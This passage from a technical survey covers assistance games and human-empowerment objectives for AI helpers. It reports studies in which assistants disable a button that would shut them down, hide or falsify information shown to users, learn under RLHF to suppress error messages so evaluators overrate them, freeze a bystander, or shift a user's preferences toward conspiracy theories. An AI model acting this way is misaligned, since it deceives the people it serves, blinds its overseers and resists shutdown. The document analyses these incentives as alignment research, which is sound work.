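The training is contrastive. It takes a batch of moments from recorded play, each with a state that followed it, and rewards the networks for matching every moment to its own later state and not to the others. A match scores highly when the dot product of the two representations is large. After enough training, the difference between two of these scores is, apart from a constant,

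$$\big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top} \psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}.$$

This difference is the assistant's reward, which it learns to maximize by ordinary reinforcement learning without needing to know what Alice wants. For example, assume Alice is equally likely to take any option open to her, and she walks to the kitchen. If one door is open, her action raises the probability of reaching the kitchen from 1/2 to 1, and the assistant's reward is 1 bit. If three doors are open, the probability rises from 1/4 to 1, and the reward is 2 bits.

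The method requires her choices to vary. If she goes to the kitchen 85% of the time and takes each of the other three options 5% of the time, her effective empowerment is 0.85 bits. If she always goes to the kitchen, her effective empowerment is zero, no matter how many doors the assistant opens.

### The link between empowerment and reward

Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people do on average. Let $J$ be the person's expected reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over everything she might want. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

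$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J, \qquad\text{or}\qquad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

The theorem assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with reliability $\beta$, that the players can eventually reach every state, and that her reward function is drawn from a uniform distribution, so every state is equally likely to be the one she wants.

The proof relies on the fact that a Boltzmann-rational person chooses almost at random when every action is worth about the same to her, so her actions carry little information about her goal. If her actions carry a lot of information, she must therefore be gaining a lot by choosing well. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the later state is so distant that no single action affects it. Her action still helps to predict that state, but only because it reveals her goal. In this limit, the theorem concerns how well her actions reveal her goal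 more than how much one action can change.

The guarantee is for the average goal, so it may not hold for a user who wants something unusual. It also weakens as people become more reliable. With an empowerment of 0.1 nats, the lower bound on $J$ is 0.86 if $\beta = 1$ but only 0.17 if $\beta = 5$. The uniform distribution is itself a belief about θ, which the assistant never updates.

In Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as theirs but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, while theirs did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes, with a simulated partner that imitates human players. The table shows average rewards.

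| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Infers the reward | Du and colleagues | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The comparison with reward inference is less informative, because the reward-inference baseline did no better than random in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. A well-trained solver for assistance games would be a stronger baseline, but nobody has run that comparison.

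In one recorded episode, the human put an onion in an empty pot, and an assistant trained to increase human empowerment added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. An assistant given the goal of delivering soup would probably have finished filling the second pot.

### Code suggestions that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tools that suggest code as a programmer types. These tools often suggest a correct line or two and then continue into a function the programmer didn't want. Its method, Empower, trains the tool to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

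It needs only a collection of finished programs. Training cuts a program at a random point, and a language model $\hat\pi$ estimates the probability of the text that follows, one token at a time. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta,$$

which means a joint probability above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. The first four together have a probability of 0.89, and all five have 0.36. With $\eta = 0.32$ the limit is 0.8, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

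The uncertainty about the user's next token is an upper bound on her empowerment, measured as the information that token carries about the later text. Predictable text therefore gives her little influence, and the assistant may as well write it. But a token that is hard to predict isn't always an important choice. A variable's name is hard to predict and recurs throughout the later text, so it would count as influential, even though the program runs the same whatever the name is.

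In simulation, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It solved more than twice as many problems with an 8-billion-parameter assistant trained by Empower as with any alternative assistant, whether untrained or trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability. The same language model had written the programs in the training data, which probably helped, but Empower also did best when a different model played the programmer.

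Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

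These figures work out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other model. People preferred Empower, which interrupted them less, even though they accepted fewer suggestions from it. The study used $\eta = 4$, which lowers the probability limit to 1/16. With that limit, the assistant in the example above would also have written the fifth token, so the study tested a much looser definition of a decision point than the simulation did. Ellis and colleagues note that all their tests used competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

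### Options that nobody wants

An assistant that maximizes empowerment can't fail by ruling out the true θ, as one with a misspecified prior can, but it ignores how much Alice values each outcome. Suppose it can open either the kitchen door or the doors of two cupboards. Opening the kitchen door gives Alice two possible outcomes, counting staying put, which is 1 bit of empowerment. Opening the cupboards gives her three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, so the assistant opens the cupboards even if she wants the kitchen 98% of the time.

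*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this gap can be arbitrarily large. An assistant may prefer to give someone control over things irrelevant to all her possible goals, even when it could have let her achieve every one of those goals. However, if she can reliably achieve many distinct goals, her empowerment must be high.

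Designers can decide which outcomes count toward empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to increase their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game, and the agents learned to build houses. The researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory, because an agent could otherwise increase its empowerment by precisely controlling its own hunger, including by making it worse. That restriction is a judgement about what matters, which the method was meant to avoid.

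The designer must make the same kind of judgement for the robot with one portion of butter. The cheddar crust suits only apple pie, but a ruined cherry pie and a ruined blueberry pie still count as different outcomes, so either crust leaves Alice with 1.58 bits of empowerment. If the designer counts only good pies, the cheddar crust leaves her with 0 bits, and the robot makes the plain crust without planning any questions.

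Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count achievable goals instead of distinguishable states. If $C_g$ is the discounted probability that a person would reach goal $g$ if she tried, her power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta > 1$ favours goals she can reach reliably. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, as before, but the measure now takes her mistakes into account. An assistant that maximises ordinary empowerment offers as many options as possible and sees no reason to ask for confirmation. Under the new measure, the best menu for a Boltzmann-rational person has about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ items, or six when $\beta$ and $\zeta$ are both 2. If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the assistant asks her to confirm it once.

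The assistant's behavior around its off switch is less reassuring. It usually lets people pause it, but it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because permanently losing its help would reduce their power. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't infer people's goals, so it can't treat an order to switch off as evidence that continuing would be harmful.

Some worthwhile choices reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

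### Empowering one person at another's expense

A designer also has to decide whose influence to increase. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. For each set of abilities, they counted how often, across 100 layouts, the bystander had lower effective empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted randomly.

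| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant was at least as bad for the bystander as the empowerment assistant, and much worse with the strongest abilities. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing brought less benefit.

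Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less, and weighting the two people equally was an arbitrary choice. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as $-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, which protects whoever has least. With $\xi = 1$ and two people who have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing her last bit. That is a strong moral position that not everyone would accept.

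### Where inferring the goal helps

Goal inference does better than empowerment when the possible goals are few and correctly listed, as in Du and colleagues' grid, where it took about half as many steps. It also does better when helping means producing one particular result. Laidlaw and colleagues' pretrained Minecraft assistant, which worked much like Empower, built far less of the house than AssistanceZero, which predicted the goal. Empowerment does better when the list of goals is likely to be wrong, or when the person can easily finish the job once an obstacle is gone.

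Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the assistant weights each goal in their sum by a belief that it updates as it watches. If the kitchen and the two cupboards were equally likely, the assistant would open the cupboards, which serve two of the three goals. Once it assigned the kitchen a probability above 1/2, it would open the kitchen. But if its prior gave the kitchen zero probability, it would always open the cupboards.

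## An assistant that shares the human's goal and still hides information

The assistants so far helped by changing the world or exchanging messages. An assistant can also change what the human sees, for example by summarizing a long web search. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an assistant that fully shares the human's goal sometimes does best to hide information from her, and gave three reasons why.

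### When each player sees only part of the world

A partially observable assistance game adds to the 2016 definition a set of possible observations for each player and a rule,

$$O(o^H, o^R \mid s', a^H, a^R),$$

which gives the probability of what each player sees after both have acted. A player's policy can depend only on that player's own past actions and observations. The human still knows $\theta$, but she may not see what the assistant did, and it may not see what she did.

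An optimal policy pair is much harder to find when both players keep collecting private observations, because the game no longer reduces to an ordinary POMDP. With two possible observations per step, a player can have 1,024 histories after ten steps, and there are $2^{1024}$ ways to assign one of two actions to each history. Finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whereas nobody has ruled out such an algorithm for POMDPs. If the players told each other everything they saw, the game would become a POMDP again.

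### What counts as interference

Let $P(o \mid s)$ be the probability that the human observes $o$ in state $s$. A second signal $\hat P$ is at most as informative as the first if some random rule $F$ could produce it from the first without knowing the state:

$$\hat P(\hat o \mid s) = \sum_o F(\hat o \mid o)\, P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

For example, a thermometer that shows the exact temperature is strictly more informative than one that shows only "warm" or "cold", because anyone can work out the word from the number but not the reverse.

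An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative signal whatever action she takes. Switching off a display to save its battery doesn't count, because leaving it on would have a different effect on the world.

Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, it tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If the assistant leaves error logging off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and the pair gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only if the installation worked, and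 the pair gets 0.5 on average.

Emmons and colleagues proved that whenever the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions. If an optimal assistant does interfere, it can take the more informative action instead, and the human can apply $F$ to what she sees. She then behaves exactly as before, so the pair is still optimal.

### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

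The argument no longer holds when the assistant knows something that the human doesn't. In another example, she asks her computer for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, some are unavailable and some are incompatible with her other software. The list shows availability but not compatibility, which only the assistant knows. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. She then picks a version, and the pair earns 1 point if it is both available and compatible.

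In the paper's setup, every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely. If the assistant leaves the list alone, she can only pick an available version at random, and she gets a usable one 53% of the time. If it removes the incompatible versions, she succeeds every time. All but one of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions interfere, and every optimal pair of policies uses some of these interfering actions. She doesn't need to know about the filtering or learn a code, because any version left on the list will work.

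Emmons and colleagues also proved that this incentive disappears if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages. At least one optimal pair of policies then involves no interference, because the assistant can show her the full list and tell her which versions are compatible. The theorem assumes that she understands the messages and can read them without effort. In practice, reading takes effort, so a filtered list may still help her more.

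### The value of information

More information never lowers a single decision-maker's expected payoff, since she can ignore it. Garber and colleagues similarly proved that in the off-switch game, more information or communication never lowers the best payoff the human and assistant can achieve together. The filtered list seems to contradict this result.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction by comparing whole policies. If the human knows only that a version is missing, removing it seems only to lose information. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the filtered list which versions are usable, which she couldn't learn from the full list. She no longer learns whether a missing version is available. Neither list can be worked out from the other, so the filtering policy doesn't interfere at the policy level, even though its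 individual actions do.

They proved that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies with no interference at the policy level. At each step, the proof selects the optimal policy that leaves the human with the least uncertainty about the world, measured by entropy. A strictly more informative policy would leave her with less uncertainty, so no optimal policy can be strictly more informative than the one selected. Repeatedly replacing a policy with a more informative one wouldn't be enough for a proof, because there are infinitely many policies and the process might never end.

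The selected policy may still overwrite what she would otherwise have seen. Suppose a faulty thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. The assistant has better evidence about the temperature and can set the display to any number. Setting the display destroys the original reading, but if the assistant always displays its best estimate and she knows this, she can learn more than she would have from the faulty reading.

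### Posing a false choice to learn a preference

The theorem guarantees that a suitable optimal pair exists, but that pair may require the human to behave strangely. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with a user choosing between two machines on a computer cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine has a graphics chip and slightly about whether its processor is made by Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. Later it must choose a machine for her, with or without a graphics chip, and choosing the type she prefers is worth 10 points.

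Suppose that neither of today's machines has a graphics chip, and one has an Intel processor and the other an AMD. Her preferred brand is worth 1 point and the other is worth 0. The assistant can show her the true descriptions, or it can make one of the machines look as if it has a graphics chip. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the expected rewards are:

| Assistant | Today's machine | Later machine | Total |
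|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the true descriptions | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Makes one look like a graphics machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the true descriptions and asks about graphics chips | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the trouble of answering |

With the true descriptions, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant still has to guess whether she wants a graphics chip. With the false description, her choice shows the assistant whether she wants one.

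She could also reveal it without any false description, by picking the first machine if she likes graphics chips and the second if she doesn't. That pair of policies also earns 10.5, but the two must agree on the code beforehand, and she must be willing to take the wrong brand. Emmons and colleagues say that a human "acts naively" if she always takes the best immediate reward when her choice won't affect the state of the world. They proved that in some games, every optimal pair needs either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes, even at the policy level. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the human has the missing information. If both can send unlimited messages, some optimal pair has a naive human and no interference.

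The assistant could just ask the human, which is better in this example unless answering loses her more than half a point. Emmons and colleagues respond to this objection that they have in mind assistants with many decisions to make, where asking about each one would be cumbersome. But one answer about graphics chips would settle every later choice of that kind, just as one false description would, so their response works only where people find questions hard to answer.

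### Simplifying a choice for an unreliable human

The third reason applies even when neither player has private information. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

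A perfectly rational user would choose correctly either way. A Boltzmann-rational user makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. At $\beta = 1$, the average rewards are

$$\text{summary: } 4 \cdot \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12 \cdot 7 \cdot \frac{e^7}{e^7 + 1} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{e}{e + 1} \approx 3.86.$$

After reading the manual, she almost never errs when 7 points are at stake, but errs 27% of the time when only 1 point is. The summary keeps her error rate below 2% in both cases. Emmons and colleagues proved that for every $\beta > 0$ there is a game like this one, in which the assistant has to interfere at both the action and the policy level.

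Less reliable people don't necessarily need simpler information, as these averages for the same example show:

| $\beta$ | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

A very unreliable user benefits from learning that 7 points are at stake, because it makes her much more careful. An appendix proves that in any single decision, information never hurts when $\beta$ is small enough. When $\beta$ is large enough, hiding information helps if it would never change which option is best. (The paper prints the inequality in this second result the wrong way round, but the proof shows the direction intended.)

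The effect comes entirely from the assumption that people are careless when the stakes are small, and the gain is less than 2%. The paper's informal explanation is that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the formula doesn't include length. The incentive to hide information disappears if the human plays optimally. Messages wouldn't remove it, because the human already has all the information.

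### Measuring the trade-off

To see how the incentives combine, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopper choosing among five products. Each product's value is $H_i + R_i$, where both are random numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper sees every $H_i$, and the assistant sees $R_i$ for some products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the shopper chooses among the rest with Boltzmann noise, judging only by $H_i$. Hiding a product with a low $R_i$ gives the shopper some of the assistant's information, but it also prevents her from using what she knows about that product.

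The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest $R_i$, counting any it can't see as 0.5. That rule gives exact averages for a shopper who picks at random and for one who always picks the highest visible $H_i$:

| Products hidden | Random shopper, assistant sees two $R_i$ | Reliable shopper, assistant sees none | Sees two | Sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
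| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations, with 30,000 games for each setting, covered the range in between and showed the same pattern. If the shopper chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she becomes more reliable, hiding too many products wastes her knowledge. The assistant should also hide more products as its own knowledge increases, and none if it knows nothing.

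Hiding products communicates only some of what the assistant knows. If the assistant could tell a reliable shopper all five values of $R_i$, she would average 1.48, compared with at most 1.42 when it hides products. Part of that gap arises because the assistant must hide the same number of products every time. Emmons and colleagues haven't tested any of these predictions on people.

### Interference or deception

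Emmons and colleagues chose the word "interference" because it leaves a human who knows the assistant's policy less certain but doesn't mislead her. She can treat the assistant as part of the environment and apply Bayes' rule to form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 30% likely happen 30% of the time. If the assistant changes its policy between games, her beliefs can stay calibrated if she knows the starting policy and the rule for changing it. A prior over policies is also enough, as long as the prior is itself calibrated.

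A simplified version of the software list shows how much Alice's conclusions depend on what she knows about the assistant. Suppose each version has an even chance of being available and, independently, an even chance of being compatible. Alice notices that version 11 is missing. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, she gives version 11 a probability of 1/3 of being available, which is correct. If she doesn't know about the filter, she is sure that version 11 is unavailable, and she is wrong a third of the time. If she knows only that half of all assistants filter their lists, her estimate is 1/5, which is correct on average across assistants but too low if hers filters and too high if it doesn't.

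So the same action can be interference for one user and deception for another, depending on what each user knows. Alice's false belief is harmless while she is choosing a version for this computer, but it could cause harm if she tells a colleague that version 11 doesn't exist. The cluster example is more troubling because a user who doesn't know the policy believes she is getting a graphics machine when there isn't one, and the assistant benefits from that belief. Most people would call this deception, even though the assistant does it for her sake.

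Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it. A notice such as "six incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, would give Alice most of the knowledge that the calibration result requires. Disclosure wouldn't work as well for the false choice, because she would have less reason to answer a question about a machine she knows doesn't exist.

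### Hidden errors under RLHF

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied systems that hide information for a worse reason. Their system is trained with RLHF by evaluators who see only a log of what it did. This setup formalises the problem of the dyed apples precisely enough to prove theorems about it. If the evaluators choose according to what they believe happened, RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the reward the behaviour appears to earn, instead of the true reward $J$.

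In the main example, a system installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA. It can also suppress error messages to hide a failed installation. The drivers are worth 1 point, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the system hides it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluators can't tell whether the system stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Their suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

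| Plan | True reward, 50% chance of success | Apparent reward, suspicion 0.5 | True reward, 10% chance of success | Apparent reward, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF trains the system to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the evaluators overestimate the result and give the system a higher score. In the second case, the evaluators are much more suspicious. The system should stop after installing the drivers, but they would take stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF trains it to attempt another installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and it means that more suspicious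 evaluators don't always get better behaviour.

Lang and colleagues proved that when RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly optimal, at least one of these two faults must be present, assuming that each state always produces the same observation. The difference between apparent and true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}.$$

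The policy that RLHF picks has a lower $J$ than a truly optimal policy and at least as high a $J_{\text{obs}}$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ must be larger. Its overestimate must therefore be larger, its underestimate smaller, or both.

In an assistance game, the assistant does the opposite in a similar situation. When Emmons and colleagues' assistant installs CUDA, it turns error logging on, because it gains nothing by making a good impression. It hides information only when doing so raises the true reward.

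Knowing the policy matters in both papers. Lang and colleagues proved that if the evaluators know the system's exact policy and reason perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$. Evaluators who know that the system always hides its errors treat a missing message as a sure sign of failure. The apparent reward for hiding errors in the first case then drops from 4.5 to its true value of 3, and RLHF selects the honest installation. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and it is just as unrealistic for the user of a trained assistant, since nobody can read a neural network's policy from its weights. Such a user can't easily tell a helpful filter from a hidden error. Emmons and colleagues accept that real assistants may hide things for a mixture of good and bad reasons.

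A training method can instead account for what the evaluators could see. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluators whether or not the system was set to hide errors. The method therefore can't learn from their feedback how they would rate each outcome.

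*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea further. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. If the training method accounted for what they believed, it could treat their approval as approval of grasping rather than hovering. An assistance game treats approval in the same way. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could help represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical.

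*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) instead adds a monitor that sees everything the system does, so that the system expects to gain nothing by deceiving an evaluator who sees only part of it.

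## Repeated play, changing preferences and several humans: what can be learned and computed

A user who can't read her assistant's policy can still learn its habits by working with it day after day, and it can learn hers. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how well two such players can do over $T$ rounds. Each round goes as follows:

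1. The human sees a new $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not $\theta^{(t)}$, and responds.
3. Both receive the reward $r$, which lies between 0 and 1.

The assistant also observes the reward, which the 2016 definition rules out. It can use the reward to judge how good its last reply was, but not to work out the next $\theta$, because a new one arrives every round.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

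$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi^H, \pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H, \pi^R; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta^{(t)}).$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences, and the second is what the players earned. With $\alpha = 1$ the players have to match the best pair, and with $\alpha = 0.63$ they have to earn 63% of its total. They succeed if their average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below.

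### Settling on a code

Suppose Alice wants tea on some days and coffee on others. She can ring a high bell or a low bell, and the assistant then brings a drink. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the bells have no other effect. Each player has four possible policies, which makes 16 pairs. Only two pairs always earn 1. In one, the high bell means tea and the low bell means coffee, and in the other, the meanings are swapped.

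Neither code is better, but Alice and the assistant have to choose the same one. If each picks a code at random every morning, they average 0.5 points a day. If they start with opposite codes and both switch after every failure, they earn nothing, because they always switch at the same time. The solution is for Alice to keep her code while the assistant adapts, so that it makes at most one mistake per bell. Networks that train together also settle on private codes, but Alice and the assistant have to find one while they are already working.

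The other difficulty is the number of policies. With 20 preferences, five human actions and five replies, there are $5^{20} \times 5^5$ policy pairs, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$.

### Choosing a menu of replies

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through the pairs by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item is a human action together with the reply it triggers, and the menu has one item per action. Given a menu $S$, the human picks the best item for her current preference:

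$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H, a^R) \in S} r(a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

Her policy follows from the menu, so only the menu remains to be chosen.

Suppose each of Alice's two bells can order one dish, and she has six equally common moods. Soup suits moods 1 to 4, noodles suit moods 1, 2 and 5, and rice suits moods 3, 4 and 6.

| Menu | Moods served |
|---|---|
| Noodles | 3 |
| Soup | 4 |
| Soup and noodles | 5 |
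| Noodles and rice | 6 |

Adding noodles to an empty menu serves three moods, but adding them to a menu that already has soup serves only one more. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. If we choose the best single dish first, we pick soup and miss the best menu. In large games, finding the best menu is computationally hard, but there are good approximation methods for submodular functions.

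The algorithm works with fractional menus, in which a bell might be half noodles and half rice. It improves the fractions step by step, then rounds them at random to get a real menu. To see where the figure of 63% comes from, suppose each bell is rounded independently, and each of $k$ bells has a $1/k$ share of a dish that suits a certain mood. The shares add up to 1, so the mood counts as fully served in the fractional menu. After rounding, the probability that none of the bells gets a suitable dish is $(1 - 1/k)^k$, which never exceeds $1/e \approx 0.37$. The real menu therefore keeps at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value.

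To use this algorithm without a central planner, the human runs it on her past preferences and plays her half of the plan. For each of her actions, the assistant keeps a separate learner that tries out replies and adapts when the best reply changes. The regret of such a learner grows as $\sqrt{ST}$ when the best reply changes $S$ times. The algorithm changes the plan only about $\sqrt{T}$ times, so $S \approx \sqrt{T}$ and the regret grows as $T^{3/4}$.

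If the players agree beforehand on a mapping from sequences of actions to menus, the human can announce each change of plan, and regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret then takes four times as many rounds, instead of 16 times without the mapping.

Both results are for $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, which would give efficient randomised algorithms for a large class of problems that seem to have none. Their proof shows that a better method would also solve a known hard problem, picking $k$ sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Alice's menu of dishes is a small case of that problem.

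### The guarantee and trained assistants

The 63% figure applies to the hardest games, so it does not limit what an assistant such as AssistanceZero can achieve. The hardness proof relies on a human who has fewer signals than preferences. If Alice had a bell for every mood, she could use each one to order the best dish for that mood, and the problem would be trivial. A user who can type a sentence has plenty of signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's action-separable games also have an optimal pair that is easy to compute. Moreover, AssistanceZero looks for a best response to a fixed human model, which is a different problem.

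The guarantee doesn't carry over to trained assistants either. It covers games in which each round is a single exchange, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction with one fixed preference, as in Minecraft. It also requires the human to run an optimisation algorithm, so it suits two programs better than a person and a program. Finally, the assistant needs to see the true reward, which is possible in a simulator but not in a kitchen. If Alice's rating were used instead, the assistant could again earn points with dyed apples.

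The bound on average regret also depends on the number of rounds, $T$. With five actions each, its main term is about $25/T^{1/4}$, leaving out logarithms and an unspecified constant. The bound guarantees nothing until this term falls below 0.63, which takes about 2.4 million rounds. With two actions each, it takes about 1,600 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

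### Preferences that respond to earlier play

The preferences in this game can change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that if preferences can respond to earlier play, regret may grow in proportion to $T$ whatever the players do.

The smallest case has three drinks and two bells. Each bell can give at most one drink a better than even chance of being served, so every day at least one drink has an even chance or less, whichever bell rings. An opponent who knows the players' habits can make Alice want that drink, so the players average at most 1/2 a point per day. Over the whole game, though, Alice wants the least requested drink on at most a third of the days. A fixed pair of strategies that served only the other two drinks would average at least 2/3, so regret grows by at least 1/6 of a point per day.

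This rules out matching the best pair but not the 63% share, because 63% of 2/3 is only 0.42. With five drinks and four bells, the best pair averages at least 0.8, and 63% of that is just over 1/2, so the 63% share is ruled out too.

The proof assumes an opponent who changes preferences to defeat the assistant. People's preferences do respond to what an assistant does, but not with that aim, so milder kinds of change may be manageable. However, assistance regret is measured in each round using the human's preference in that round, so an assistant that can influence her preferences could score well by making her easier to please.

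### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which the assistant's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the state of the world. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. With his original preferences, a day without conspiracy theories is worth 10 to him and a day with them is worth −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, for whom a day with them is worth 100 and a day without them −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences. Over ten days, the totals are:

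| Preferences that count | Never show them | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's preferences on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob's original preferences | 100 | −1,000 |

If each day is judged by the preferences Bob holds that day, converting him is worthwhile whenever the system plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement resemble this case. They compare RLHF to judging every day by Bob's final preferences, since raters judge a response after it has affected them.

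The same incentive can arise in a cooperative task. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of Overcooked in which the human comes to enjoy whichever job she does more often, delivering onions or fetching plates. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who enjoys delivering onions collects more reward. A robot that maximised her current enjoyment might block the plates until she switched to onions.

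Counting only Bob's original preferences gives the answer most people would want in this case, but the wrong answer in others. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that counted only his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. If Bob had already been a believer when the designers learned his preferences, the system would keep him a believer.

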